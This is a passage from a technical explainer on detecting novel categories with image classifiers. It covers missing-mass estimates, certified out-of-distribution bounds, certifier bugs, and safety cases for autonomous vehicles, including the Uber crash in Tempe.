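| Sets with a joker reach the intended coverage, with a split of α fixed in advance | Proof for exchangeable data, at any sample size |
| The same, after limiting α_unseen to the estimated missing mass | Proof only for very large samples, with further assumptions |
| The same, with a split chosen by cross-validation | Experiments |
| Octadion and colleagues' sets reach the intended average coverage over categories with calibration photographs | Proof for exchangeable data |
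| Their method helps categories without calibration photographs | Experiments on ImageNet and one plant dataset |

Octadion and colleagues point out that no procedure could prove coverage for a category with no calibration photographs. Their 300 categories were in the classifier's training data, so the experiment is not evidence about novel categories. They also couldn't demonstrate an improvement with fewer than about 35 test photographs per category, even for the method that saw the test labels. The median category has three held-out photographs in the plant collection they used and two in a large nature collection. A survey that claims good coverage of its rarest listed species will usually have too few photographs to show it.

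### Same river, next year, another river

Exchangeability is plausible if the 2,000 identified specimens and the later ones are random draws from the same river under the same conditions. The Good–Turing estimate then accounts for rare species that live in the river but haven't yet been sampled. It doesn't account for a species that arrives next year, because nothing in the old sample depends on it. Moving the camera to another river can also change the mix of species, and the estimate could then be wrong by any amount.

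A new camera on the same river changes the pictures but doesn't affect the Good–Turing estimate, which uses only the experts' labels. The prediction sets and the image-based test depend on the pictures, so they can fail badly. Octadion and colleagues calibrated prediction sets on clean photographs to contain the right name 90% of the time. After a severe change in contrast, the sets contained it only 5% of the time, and 76% of images got an empty set.

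Specimens from one net may not be exchangeable with those from the next, since insects of the same species often cluster. Suppose the 2,000 specimens came from 20 nets of 100 and, besides the 40 species seen once, included three species seen 20 times each, every one of them confined to a single net. The Good–Turing estimate remains 2% because it uses only the number of species seen once. If the laboratory instead leaves out a whole net at a time, 100 of the 2,000 specimens belong to a species absent from every other net, so the estimate for the next net is 5%.

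The same calculation works for whole rivers, if the laboratory has sampled several and the next one is like a random choice from the same group. It also works for years, though few surveys have many years of comparable data. The Finnish lake survey in effect left out one year, 2022, and 0.4% of that year's specimens belonged to categories missing in 2021. A single year can't show how much that figure varies. Xie and colleagues suggest reweighting the data when the mix of categories changes, but leave this for future work.

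### Using the estimate in a risk budget

If the classifier's categories include every species in the river sample, the risk budget can use π = 2%. A survey of 10,000 specimens would then contain about 200 novel ones, and at a 5% miss rate the classifier would miss about 10 of them. Over the likely range for π, 1.2% to 2.8%, it would miss between 6 and 14. For the mixture method, 2.8% is the safer choice.

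The laboratory has to recalculate π whenever it changes the list. More labelling usually reduces π, as in the CelebA experiment, where tripling the number of labelled images cut the share of new people from 33% to 5%. Species that may arrive in future need a separate allowance based on expert judgement or on records of past arrivals.

The budget also multiplies π by the harm of a miss, and that harm may depend on which species are missing. As Colombi and colleagues point out, the missing mass doesn't distinguish between many extremely rare unseen categories and one that is moderately common. They instead put an upper limit on how common any unseen category can be, using records of which categories were present in each sample. If a regional checklist has 500 species and the survey has n independent nets, then with 95% confidence no unseen species on the checklist occurs in more than this share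 of nets:

ln(500/0.05)/n

With 200 nets the limit is 4.6%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 920 nets. Without a checklist, no useful limit can be fixed in advance, but Colombi and colleagues derive one from the data under a mild condition on how common the categories are. They also use these limits to decide when to stop sampling. In simulations with spurious rare categories, their rule remained reliable, while rules based on estimated completeness sometimes stopped too early or required much more sampling. If the concern is one harmful invader, such a limit is more useful than π, provided that the invader was already in the river during sampling.

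## What formal verification can prove about novel inputs

Held-back species, calibration sets and river samples all lead to statements about averages. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a network meets a requirement for every input in a stated region. An assessor might reasonably hope for such a proof about unlisted insects, but the proofs researchers have produced about unfamiliar images since 2018 cover only regions that are either very far from any real photograph or very close to one that somebody already has.

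### A proof about one photograph

A verification problem consists of a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as:

for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))

Here f is the network, P describes the region and Q is the requirement. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove the statement or find a *counterexample*, an input in the region for which the network breaks the requirement. The field's oldest benchmark is a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and returns one of five pieces of advice. One requirement is that it never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The engineers could write the region for this requirement as a range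 for each of the five measurements.

For photographs, the usual requirement is *local robustness*, which means the classifier must give the same label to every image that differs from a given photograph by at most r in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Mathematicians call this set of images a *ball* of radius r.

A classifier is locally robust at an image if it gives the same label to every image in a surrounding ball, meaning every image within a small distance of the original. This is a sensible requirement for a photo of a mayfly if mayflies are one of the classifier's categories. If beetles are not a category and the classifier calls one a mayfly, a proof of local robustness would show only that it also calls every slight variation of that image a mayfly. A more useful requirement for such images is that the classifier's confidence in any label never exceeds some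 limit anywhere in the ball.

*Interval bound propagation* is the simplest way to prove such a limit. It replaces each number in the network with a range and carries the ranges forward layer by layer. Suppose a photograph of an unlisted insect has only two pixels, with values 0.6 and 0.4, and the radius is 0.1. Unit A adds the pixels, and unit B subtracts the second from the first. Both units then replace any negative result with zero (a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU). The mayfly score exceeds the caddisfly score by A − 3B.

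| | In the photograph | Lowest in the ball | Highest in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Unit A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Unit B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| A − 3B | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

A − 3B is highest when A is at its highest and B is at its lowest. With two categories, softmax gives the mayfly a share of 1/(1 + exp(−difference)), which is 60% for the photograph itself and at most 77% anywhere in the ball. The caddisfly's share is at most 60%, so 77% is a certified upper bound on the confidence in either name.

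A real layer has many weights, and the rule is the same for all of them:

upper = ReLU(W₊ × previous upper + W₋ × previous lower + b)
lower = ReLU(W₊ × previous lower + W₋ × previous upper + b)

W₊ is the layer's weight matrix with the negative weights set to zero, W₋ is the same matrix with the positive weights set to zero, and b is the layer's constant term.

The bound is correct but loose. A reaches 1.2 only when the pixels are 0.7 and 0.5, and B reaches zero only when both are 0.5. No image meets both conditions, and the true maximum is 73%. If the requirement were "no name above 76%", interval bounds alone couldn't prove it. A verifier can then split the region, for example where pixel 1 is 0.6, and bound each half separately. The bounds for the two halves are 75% and 71%, which proves the requirement.

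This strategy of splitting whatever remains undecided is *branch and bound*. For images, verifiers more often split on a ReLU, treating negative and non-negative inputs to it as separate subproblems. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the search faster in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* by skipping subproblems that would probably need further splitting anyway. This cut the average time on 500 problems by 17 to 30%. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST) and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which are still standard test cases for verifiers.

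Deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks, so a method that always did it in polynomial time would give polynomial-time solutions to every problem in the class NP. No such method is known. This result concerns the hardest networks rather than typical ones, and it doesn't show that exponential time is unavoidable. In practice, verifiers run under a time limit and sometimes return no answer.

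### Why "unlisted" is not a region

A verifier needs the condition P as a formula about pixel values, and nobody has one for "this image shows an insect that isn't on the list". Such a formula would be a perfect novelty detector, so the survey could use it directly and would not need to verify the classifier.

The same problem arises with familiar inputs. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) observes that it is often impractical or impossible to write a specification of what a network should do with images. This is one reason so much of the field works on local robustness, which can be specified with only an image and a radius around it.

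Cordeiro and colleagues discuss the same gap in terms of the *data manifold*, the inputs that a network will receive in use. They think specifications should cover only those inputs, since there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. Usually no one can define the manifold precisely, so people approximate it by small regions around the training images. In the insect survey, that approximation leaves out the unlisted insects, which belong to the manifold because they are caught in the net but appear in none of the training images.

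Better specification languages make requirements easier to state. The standard language, VNN-LIB, describes ranges for the inputs and outputs of a single network. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness requirement that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Two newer languages, Vehicle and the one in CAISAR, let the user refer to a whole dataset and define a requirement once. CAISAR also handles requirements that involve several networks. The survey could use it to state that whenever a second network classifies an insect as unlisted, the classifier's confidence stays below 50%. But a proof of this would only relate the outputs of the two networks, so it would not help with an insect that both misclassify.

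Researchers have therefore used regions that they can define. One consists of everything sufficiently far from the training data, and the other is a small ball around a picture that somebody already knows to be novel. (Another option is to assume a limit on the classifier's errors and verify the rest of the system, which is a matter for the safety case.)

### Confidence far from the training data

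The first important result was negative. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a ReLU network eventually becomes almost certain of some category as its input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, within each of which every category's score is a linear function of the pixels. If all of an image's pixel values are multiplied by a growing factor, the image eventually enters a region it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate. If the mayfly's score rises by 2 for each unit of the factor and the caddisfly's by 1, the gap between them grows without limit, and softmax turns a gap of 10 into a share of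 99.995%. The theorem requires only that no two categories have scores with identical slopes in that region, and ordinary training would hardly ever produce identical slopes. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only delays the effect.

Pixel values can't grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues tested whether networks also give high confidence within the allowed range. They multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor needed was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the dataset. They then clipped every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1, which produced valid images that showed no object. On each of the four datasets, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of these images.

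Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fixed this by adding two density models to the classifier, one for known images and one for a large collection of other pictures:

p_c(x) = [p_in(x) × s_c(x) + λ × p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ × p_out(x)]

Here s_c is the ordinary softmax share of category c, p_in and p_out are the two densities, K is the number of categories, and λ is the assumed ratio of other pictures to known ones. The classifier behaves as usual where p_in is much larger than p_out, and gives every category a share close to 1/K where p_out is much larger.

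Each density is a sum of bell curves, which is less accurate than a modern generative model but allows exact statements about inputs far away. If all the bell curves for the other pictures are wider than those for known images, p_out must dominate at a great enough distance. Meinke and Hein calculate a distance beyond which confidence in any category exceeds 1/K by at most a chosen margin. The formula also limits confidence throughout a ball of inputs. With ten categories, if p_in is at most 1% of λ × p_out everywhere in the ball, confidence there is at most 10.9%.

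Researchers compared their model with other detectors by searching for high-confidence predictions on images within a set distance of random noise. On datasets with ten categories, their model's confidence provably stayed below 11% for all such images. Every other method they tested gave high confidence to at least one of these images on at least one dataset.

A broken camera might produce noise of this kind, but a mayfly absent from the training categories lies close to the training data. Hein and colleagues had already found that detecting noise has little to do with detecting new kinds of objects. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. This increased its AUROC on the altered noise from 3.5% to 99.9%, but its AUROC on the everyday objects of CIFAR-100 went from 85.6% to 85.2%.

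### Certified bounds around pictures of other things

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, turned to balls around real pictures of novel objects. Their method, GOOD, applies interval bound propagation to each outlier picture during training. For every pair of categories k and l, this gives an upper bound u_kl on how far the score of k can exceed the score of l anywhere in the ball. Putting these bounds into softmax limits the confidence:

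confidence ≤ the largest, over k, of 1/[exp(−u_k1) + exp(−u_k2) + … + exp(−u_kK)]

Training then adds a penalty based on the largest u_kl to the usual loss on known images. Interval bounds are normally very loose for a network trained without them, but with this penalty the network learns weights that keep the bounds small. The radius starts near zero and grows during training, because the early bounds would otherwise be too large for training to work.

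The outliers were 50 million small web pictures. Some of them showed categories from the classifier's training, and forcing low confidence on those pictures also lowered confidence on known images. A variant called GOOD80 therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest confidence bounds. When trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, GOOD80 guarantees that no image within a radius of 0.01 of a chimpanzee photograph gets a confidence above 22.7%. With ten categories, the lowest possible value is 10%.

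Bitterwolf and colleagues summarize many such bounds with a *guaranteed AUROC*, which is the AUROC computed after replacing each novel image's confidence with its certified upper bound. Altering the novel images within the radius cannot push the real AUROC below this figure. In the table, the last row is for GOOD80 and the others are for the version that penalizes every outlier. SVHN is a collection of house numbers, and "plain" means the same kind of network with ordinary training.

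| Known images | Radius | Novel images | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | Accuracy (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | Clothing | 100% | 78.0% | 98.7% (99.4%) |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | Letters | 99.0% | 3.3% | 98.7% (99.4%) |
| SVHN | 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 96.3% (95.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 42.3% | 90.1% (90.1%) |

The house-number result is excellent, but house numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles. Letters do resemble digits, and the guaranteed AUROC for them was only 3.3%, although the ordinary AUROC was 99%. The best attack lowered the AUROC to 53.8%, so the true worst case lies between 3.3% and 53.8%.

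The guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% in the last row doesn't establish that GOOD80 would beat random guessing under attack. Guessing gives 50%, and no change to the pixels could reduce that. Penalizing every outlier raised the guaranteed AUROC to 54.2% but cut the ordinary AUROC to 70.0%. In the same tests, the density model from Meinke and Hein had a guaranteed AUROC of zero on every novel dataset.

### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

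Interval bounds get wider with each layer, so GOOD needs shallow networks, which are less accurate than the best classifiers on harder tasks. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) reports 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for GOOD80 retrained with a different set of outliers, against 95% for an ordinary deeper network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, GOOD's accuracy stayed below 25%.

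Their own method, ProoD, certifies a separate small network and leaves the classifier alone. The small network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability q(x) that an image shows a known category. The combined system gives category c the share:

p_c(x) = q(x) × s_c(x) + [1 − q(x)]/K

Since the classifier's own share s_c can never exceed 1, a bound on q is enough to limit the confidence:

confidence ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × (highest q in the ball)

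Suppose there are ten categories, and interval bounds prove that q is at most 0.2 throughout the ball. The confidence is then at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, whatever the classifier outputs. If the system raises an alarm whenever confidence is below 0.5, it will raise one for every image in the ball. The proof does not use the classifier's weights, so the classifier can be any size.

The same formula limits the confidence for listed insects. If the discriminator gives a listed mayfly a q of 0.4, the system's confidence can't exceed 46%, and the system raises a false alarm. Training treats known images and worst-case outliers as equally common, which generally makes q low. Meinke and colleagues therefore shift the discriminator towards "known" after training, and for CIFAR-10 their chosen shift multiplied the odds by about 20. A shift of that size raises a certified q of 0.2 to 0.83 and the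 limit on confidence from 28% to 85%, so the guarantee still holds but is much less useful.

The radius was 0.01 in all the tests in the next table. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs of nine groups of animals.

| Known images | Novel images | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | Accuracy (plain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.3% | 53.3% | 94.99% (95.01%) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.3% | 77.16% (77.38%) |
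| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% | 97.25% (96.34%) |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.4% | 97.25% (96.34%) |

ProoD reduces accuracy very little. Its guarantees were lower for flowers than for aircraft, and Meinke and colleagues point out that flowers are hard to separate provably from pictures of insects sitting on flowers. Results under actual attacks were within 1.4 percentage points of the guarantees, so the weakness was in the networks themselves, and a tighter method of proof would hardly have improved the guarantees.

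ProoD also removes the overconfidence far from the data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, so as an input moves farther from the data and the activations grow, q falls towards zero and every category's share approaches 1/K. Meinke and colleagues prove this under a mild condition, which held in every case they checked.

The most important limitation for the insect survey concerns guarantees at a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues also set the threshold so that the system accepted 95% of known images, and asked what share of novel images it would provably still reject. They concluded that no method then available, including ProoD, could give a useful guarantee of this kind.

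### Detectors that attackers defeated

Most detectors have no proof of robustness. Their builders attack them and report them as robust if the attacks fail, but other attacks might still succeed. Meinke and colleagues re-examined two published defences with attacks better suited to them, and found both far less robust than the original papers had reported.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) repeated these tests more widely. It allowed each CIFAR-10 pixel to change by up to 8/255, about three times the radius in the ProoD tests, and attacked images of known categories as well as novel ones. Almost every defence then did worse than random guessing. Some of the original evaluations had attacked the classifier's predicted category instead of the detector's score, which is a much weaker test. The paper's own detector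 held up better, but the evidence for its robustness is again that attacks failed.

If the proof and the program behind it are correct, no attack within a certified bound's radius can overturn the bound. The bound doesn't cover larger changes or other kinds of change, such as a sticker on the object. ProoD's proofs also don't cover altered pictures of listed objects, so somebody could still alter a picture of a listed mayfly to make it raise an alarm.

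### Newer certificates

A second line of work uses *smoothing*, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and combines the results. If enough of the copies get the same answer, the combined answer provably stays the same for any image within a certain distance of the original. Because the calculation relies on random samples, the guarantee usually holds with high probability rather than certainty.

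*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies detectors in this way for any network architecture, with no extra training. It measures distance as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Across all its detection measures, it reports an average improvement over earlier approaches of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. Smoothing is still used in robust detectors, for example in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026).

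*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from an output, such as "known", to approximate the set of inputs that produce it. An inner approximation contains only inputs that the network certainly calls known, while an outer approximation leaves out only inputs that it certainly calls outliers. This comes closer to what an assessor wants, since the regions don't have to be balls around particular examples.

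The paper's only demonstration for novelty uses points in a plane, with two clusters of known points and a small network, and both calculations took less than seven seconds. Images are much harder. In tests on small pictures of traffic signs, only a patch of between 9 and 36 pixels could vary, yet the inner approximation still reached its target within ten minutes in only 70% of cases for one type of network and 85% for another. The paper uses "certified outlier" to mean a point that the network is certain to label an outlier, though that label could be wrong.

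Certificates for altered images involve a trade-off similar to the one in setting the alarm threshold. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that provably refuses every attack within a set distance but also refuses some harmless images. An older type of detector guarantees that anything it flags is an attack, but it misses some attacks. Neither guarantee concerns novel categories.

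### The next insect is outside the ball

Apart from the results about distant inputs and points in a plane, all these certificates cover a ball around an image that somebody already has. Each colour value in a digital image has 256 possible levels, so a radius of 0.01 allows it to change by up to two levels in either direction. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the ball contains roughly 5^150,528 images, a number with about 105,000 digits, but they all look the same to a person. If the same dead beetle turns slightly as it sinks through the ethanol, the pixels along its outline change by much more than 0.01, so its next photograph is outside the ball, and a photograph of another beetle species is even further away.

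The survey could instead calculate a new upper bound on the network's confidence for each photograph as it arrives, since the calculation doesn't need the insect's correct name. But the bound covers the photograph itself as well as small changes to it, so it can't be lower than the network's confidence on the original. If the network gives an unlisted species 94% for "mayfly", the bound is at least 94%. Certification can show that small changes to a picture wouldn't remove an existing alarm, but it can't flag a specimen that the detector missed. If a detector flags 80 of 100 novel specimens and 50 of those alarms are certified, it still misses 20% of the specimens when nobody tampers with the images.

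Bitterwolf and colleagues say that their guarantees generalize to datasets absent from training. This is true in that the network also had low certified bounds around many of the images tested from those datasets, but the proof doesn't predict how often new unlisted species will get low bounds. The survey needs held-back species to estimate that, and the same limits apply to what 30 or 59 of them can show. The proofs for activation-box monitors similarly don't cover all the inputs the monitors will receive.

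Certified bounds are useful when someone could gain by slightly altering an image, for example to get a pest past a system that screens photographs of imported insects. They also cover accidental changes within the certified radius, such as faint camera noise. The survey's main risk is an unlisted species that looks like a listed one, and for that risk the bounds provide no information beyond a measured miss rate.

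### When the certifier is wrong

The program that calculates these bounds can have bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines the code of one published certifier for ordinary local robustness. That certifier relies on a *Lipschitz bound* L, which limits how fast the difference between two scores can change as the image changes. If the mayfly's score exceeds every other score by 3 and L is 2, no change to the image smaller than 1.5 can alter the name the classifier gives it.

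They found three ways to make the program certify images that weren't robust:

- For some networks with very small weights in one layer, a bug made the calculated L far too small. With one such digit classifier, the program reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 images that the program had certified.
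- A second bug made the program certify any output in which all the scores were equal. Such an output is as fragile as possible, since the slightest change can put any category ahead.
- Rounding errors could make L come out as exactly zero, in which case no change to the image seems to matter.

The second bug is a problem for novelty detection. Exactly equal scores are rare, but outlier exposure trains a network to produce nearly equal scores on unfamiliar pictures.

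The program's method of estimating L also could not guarantee a high enough estimate, even if the code had no bugs. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks a proof of the program's correctness. The replacement calculates with exact fractions, though they note that some rounding issues remain elsewhere. Verifying a program this way takes roughly ten times as much effort as writing it. Their findings show that a correct theorem in a paper doesn't guarantee a correct certificate, but they concern one program and are not evidence of bugs in GOOD or ProoD.

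The proof may also be about something other than the system in use. Verifiers usually check a copy of the network in an exchange format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in one sentence with no mathematical definition. Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network in use rounds its calculations.

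Alberti and colleagues add that systems often rescale their inputs before the network receives them, and that the specification leaves this step out. Suppose the survey's software subtracts the average brightness from each pixel and divides by 0.25. A radius of 0.01 at the network's input is then only 0.0025 in the original photograph. That is less than one of the 255 steps between black and white, so the certified ball contains no digital photograph except the original.

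An assessor should therefore ask for the radius in steps of camera brightness and check that the verified file matches the network in service. Attacking some of the certified images is also worthwhile, because a single successful attack inside a certified ball would prove that something in the verification chain is wrong.

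## Building the safety case for the whole system

Even a correct certificate describes only the network, but an assessor has to judge the whole system, including the software that acts on the classifier's output and the response to an alarm. Developers of trains, aircraft and road vehicles justify such a system with a *safety case*, a written argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The insect survey could defend its species counts in the same way, but a vehicle is a more demanding example because the survey's mistakes injure nobody and a taxonomist can correct them weeks later.

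### A camera that must not misname an obstacle

Imagine a driverless tug that pulls trailers around a factory yard. Its camera sorts whatever lies ahead into people, vehicles, pallets and litter. The tug stops for the first three and drives over litter, so the dangerous error is to name an unlisted obstacle, such as a fallen gas cylinder, as litter. A short safety case, with made-up figures, might look like this:

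| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tug hits an unlisted obstacle at most once in 50,000 operating hours |
| Operating domain | This yard, in daylight, without snow, at up to 10 km/h |
| Detector evidence | In tests in the yard, the camera missed 5% of obstacles from held-back categories |
| Fallback | After an alarm, the tug brakes and waits for a worker; it fails to stop in time once in 1,000 alarms |
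| Assumptions | The tug meets one unlisted obstacle per 100 hours; future obstacles resemble the held-back ones; the camera names 20% of the obstacles it misses as litter |

The parts combine into one number:

collisions per hour = encounters per hour × (miss rate × share of misses named litter + detection rate × fallback failure rate)
= 0.01 × (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00011

That is one collision in about 9,100 hours, more than five times the claimed rate. A 95% detection rate isn't enough here. The shortfall comes mainly from misses, which contribute about ten times as much as fallback failures.

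An assessor can examine each row separately. The 5% comes from categories the developer chose to hold back, so much of the argument depends on future obstacles resembling them. The encounter rate needs evidence from the yard, such as a log in which workers identified everything the tug encountered. Restricting the tug to daylight requires a light sensor, or a rule about who may switch it on and when.

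### How the fallback changes what the detector must achieve

Suppose the tug keeps rolling after an alarm while it requests instructions from a remote operator, and this response fails once in 100 alarms instead of once in 1,000. Even with a detector that never missed anything, there would then be one collision in 10,000 hours, so improving the camera could not make the claim true.

The developer could also remove "litter" from the list of things the tug may drive over. The tug would then stop for any unlisted obstacle that the camera detected, whatever label the camera assigned to it. With the original brakes, the expected rate would be one collision in 100,000 hours, which meets the claim without a novelty detector, but the tug would also stop for every plastic bag. A novelty detector is most valuable when the system has to treat some objects as harmless, because a wrong label can then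 cause harm.

Stopping is a good fallback for a slow tug in a fenced yard, but on a motorway it may cause a collision. An aircraft in flight can't stop, though during a landing it can climb away and try again if the alarm comes early enough. A safety case should therefore include the time the fallback needs, and the detector's miss rate should include alarms that come too late.

### When a second sensor multiplies the miss rates

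The tug's developer might add a laser scanner designed to stop the tug for any solid object. Suppose it also misses 5% of unlisted obstacles. If its misses are independent of the camera's, together they miss 5% × 5% = 0.25% of unlisted obstacles. With the other figures unchanged, the tug has one collision in about 67,000 hours, and the claim holds.

Independence also greatly reduces the testing needed. As with the insects, the developer can show that one sensor misses fewer than 5% of obstacles by testing it on 59 randomly chosen ones without a miss. Showing directly that the pair misses fewer than 0.25% takes about 1,200.

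Now suppose that 10% of unlisted obstacles are low and dark. Each sensor misses 41% of these and 1% of the rest, so it still misses 5% overall. Even if the sensors fail independently on any given kind of obstacle, both miss 41% × 41%, or about 17%, of the low, dark ones. Overall, both miss 1.7% of obstacles, nearly seven times the 0.25% found by multiplying the averages. The tug then has one collision in about 23,000 hours, so the claim fails.

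For novel categories, the training list can be a shared cause of failure. Two cameras whose networks learned from the same photographs will probably miss many of the same unlisted objects. Pairing a camera with the scanner works better because the scanner measures shape and distance without having to identify the object. A second sensor also adds false alarms. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and the tug stops when either does, the false-alarm rate rises to 19%.

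Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this kind of analysis for freight trains with no staff on board. They confine machine learning to the obstacle detector, so developers can assess the rest under ordinary railway standards. For the detector they use UL 4600, a standard for autonomous systems. Their design has three camera modules with two channels each. The train accepts a result only if all three modules agree, and otherwise falls back to a safe state.

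They calculate a rate below 10⁻⁷ hazardous failures per hour and conclude that such a detector is already certifiable for trains running at up to 120 km/h. They set that speed limit because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. They consider a convincing safety case for driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now.

The result assumes that the channels fail independently, which is hard to defend for unlisted obstacles. Suppose a train meets one obstacle per 1,000 hours, 1% of obstacles are of some unlisted kind, and all six channels together miss 5% of that kind. These misses alone would cause five hazardous failures in ten million hours, five times the limit. Peleska and colleagues suggest reducing the hazard rate by adding other types of sensors, such as radar or laser scanners. This would probably also reduce the shared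 causes of failure.

### When the label kept changing: the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

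| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
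| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of its category, such as following the lane. It discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. An object labeled "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. Because the woman's label kept changing, the software repeatedly discarded the positions that showed her walking steadily across the road.

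The label "other" was an alarm in the sense used for the insect survey, and the system first raised it more than five seconds before the crash. This didn't help, because the system treated unknown objects as stationary. A better novelty detector feeding the same software could have made matters worse, because more moving objects would have been labeled "other" and predicted to stay still.

The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres from the crash point and travelling at 45 mph. Uber had limited how hard and how abruptly the software could brake, and had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking. Even with the limits and the delay, a simple calculation gives a stopping distance of about 62 metres.

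Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. By then it could no longer avoid the collision, and its design didn't allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe. So with 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and the car began to slow gently.

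The main fallback was the operator, who had been looking down while a television show streamed on her phone. Uber had removed a second operator from its cars and rarely checked how attentive the remaining one was. The car's factory-fitted collision avoidance system could have been a second safeguard, but it was designed to switch off during these tests.

The crash happened inside Uber's operating domain, on a mapped route, in dry weather and within the speed limit. Afterward, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes and brakes hard even when braking can only soften the impact. Uber also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

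### Proving safety from a bound on perception errors

Formally verifying networks is hard because nobody can define "an unlisted obstacle" in pixels. Some researchers avoid this problem by assuming a limit on the errors in the network's output, then proving that the rest of the system stays safe within that limit. The proof deals with distances and speeds instead of images.

Suppose the tug needs 2 metres to stop, and its estimate of the distance to an obstacle is never more than 1 metre too high. If it brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 3 metres, the true distance is at least 2 metres, so it always stops in time, ignoring the short gap between camera frames. This proof holds regardless of how the network works.

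A *perception contract* states such an assumption formally. For each true state of the vehicle, it lists the outputs that the perception software may produce. A contract has to meet two conditions:

- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe whichever of the listed outputs its controller receives.
- **Conformance:** the software's actual output is always one of those listed.

As Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, explain, earlier researchers could prove correctness but only checked conformance against data.

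Miao and colleagues use the idea while the vehicle is moving. Their method works out which true states could have produced each output, then acts as if the riskiest were real. They tested it on simulated cruise control in different weather, in 45 scenarios where the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept the vehicle safe in 33 (73%) and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. They suggest the other 12 failed because the sets of possible states, which a network had learned from data, didn't always contain the true one.

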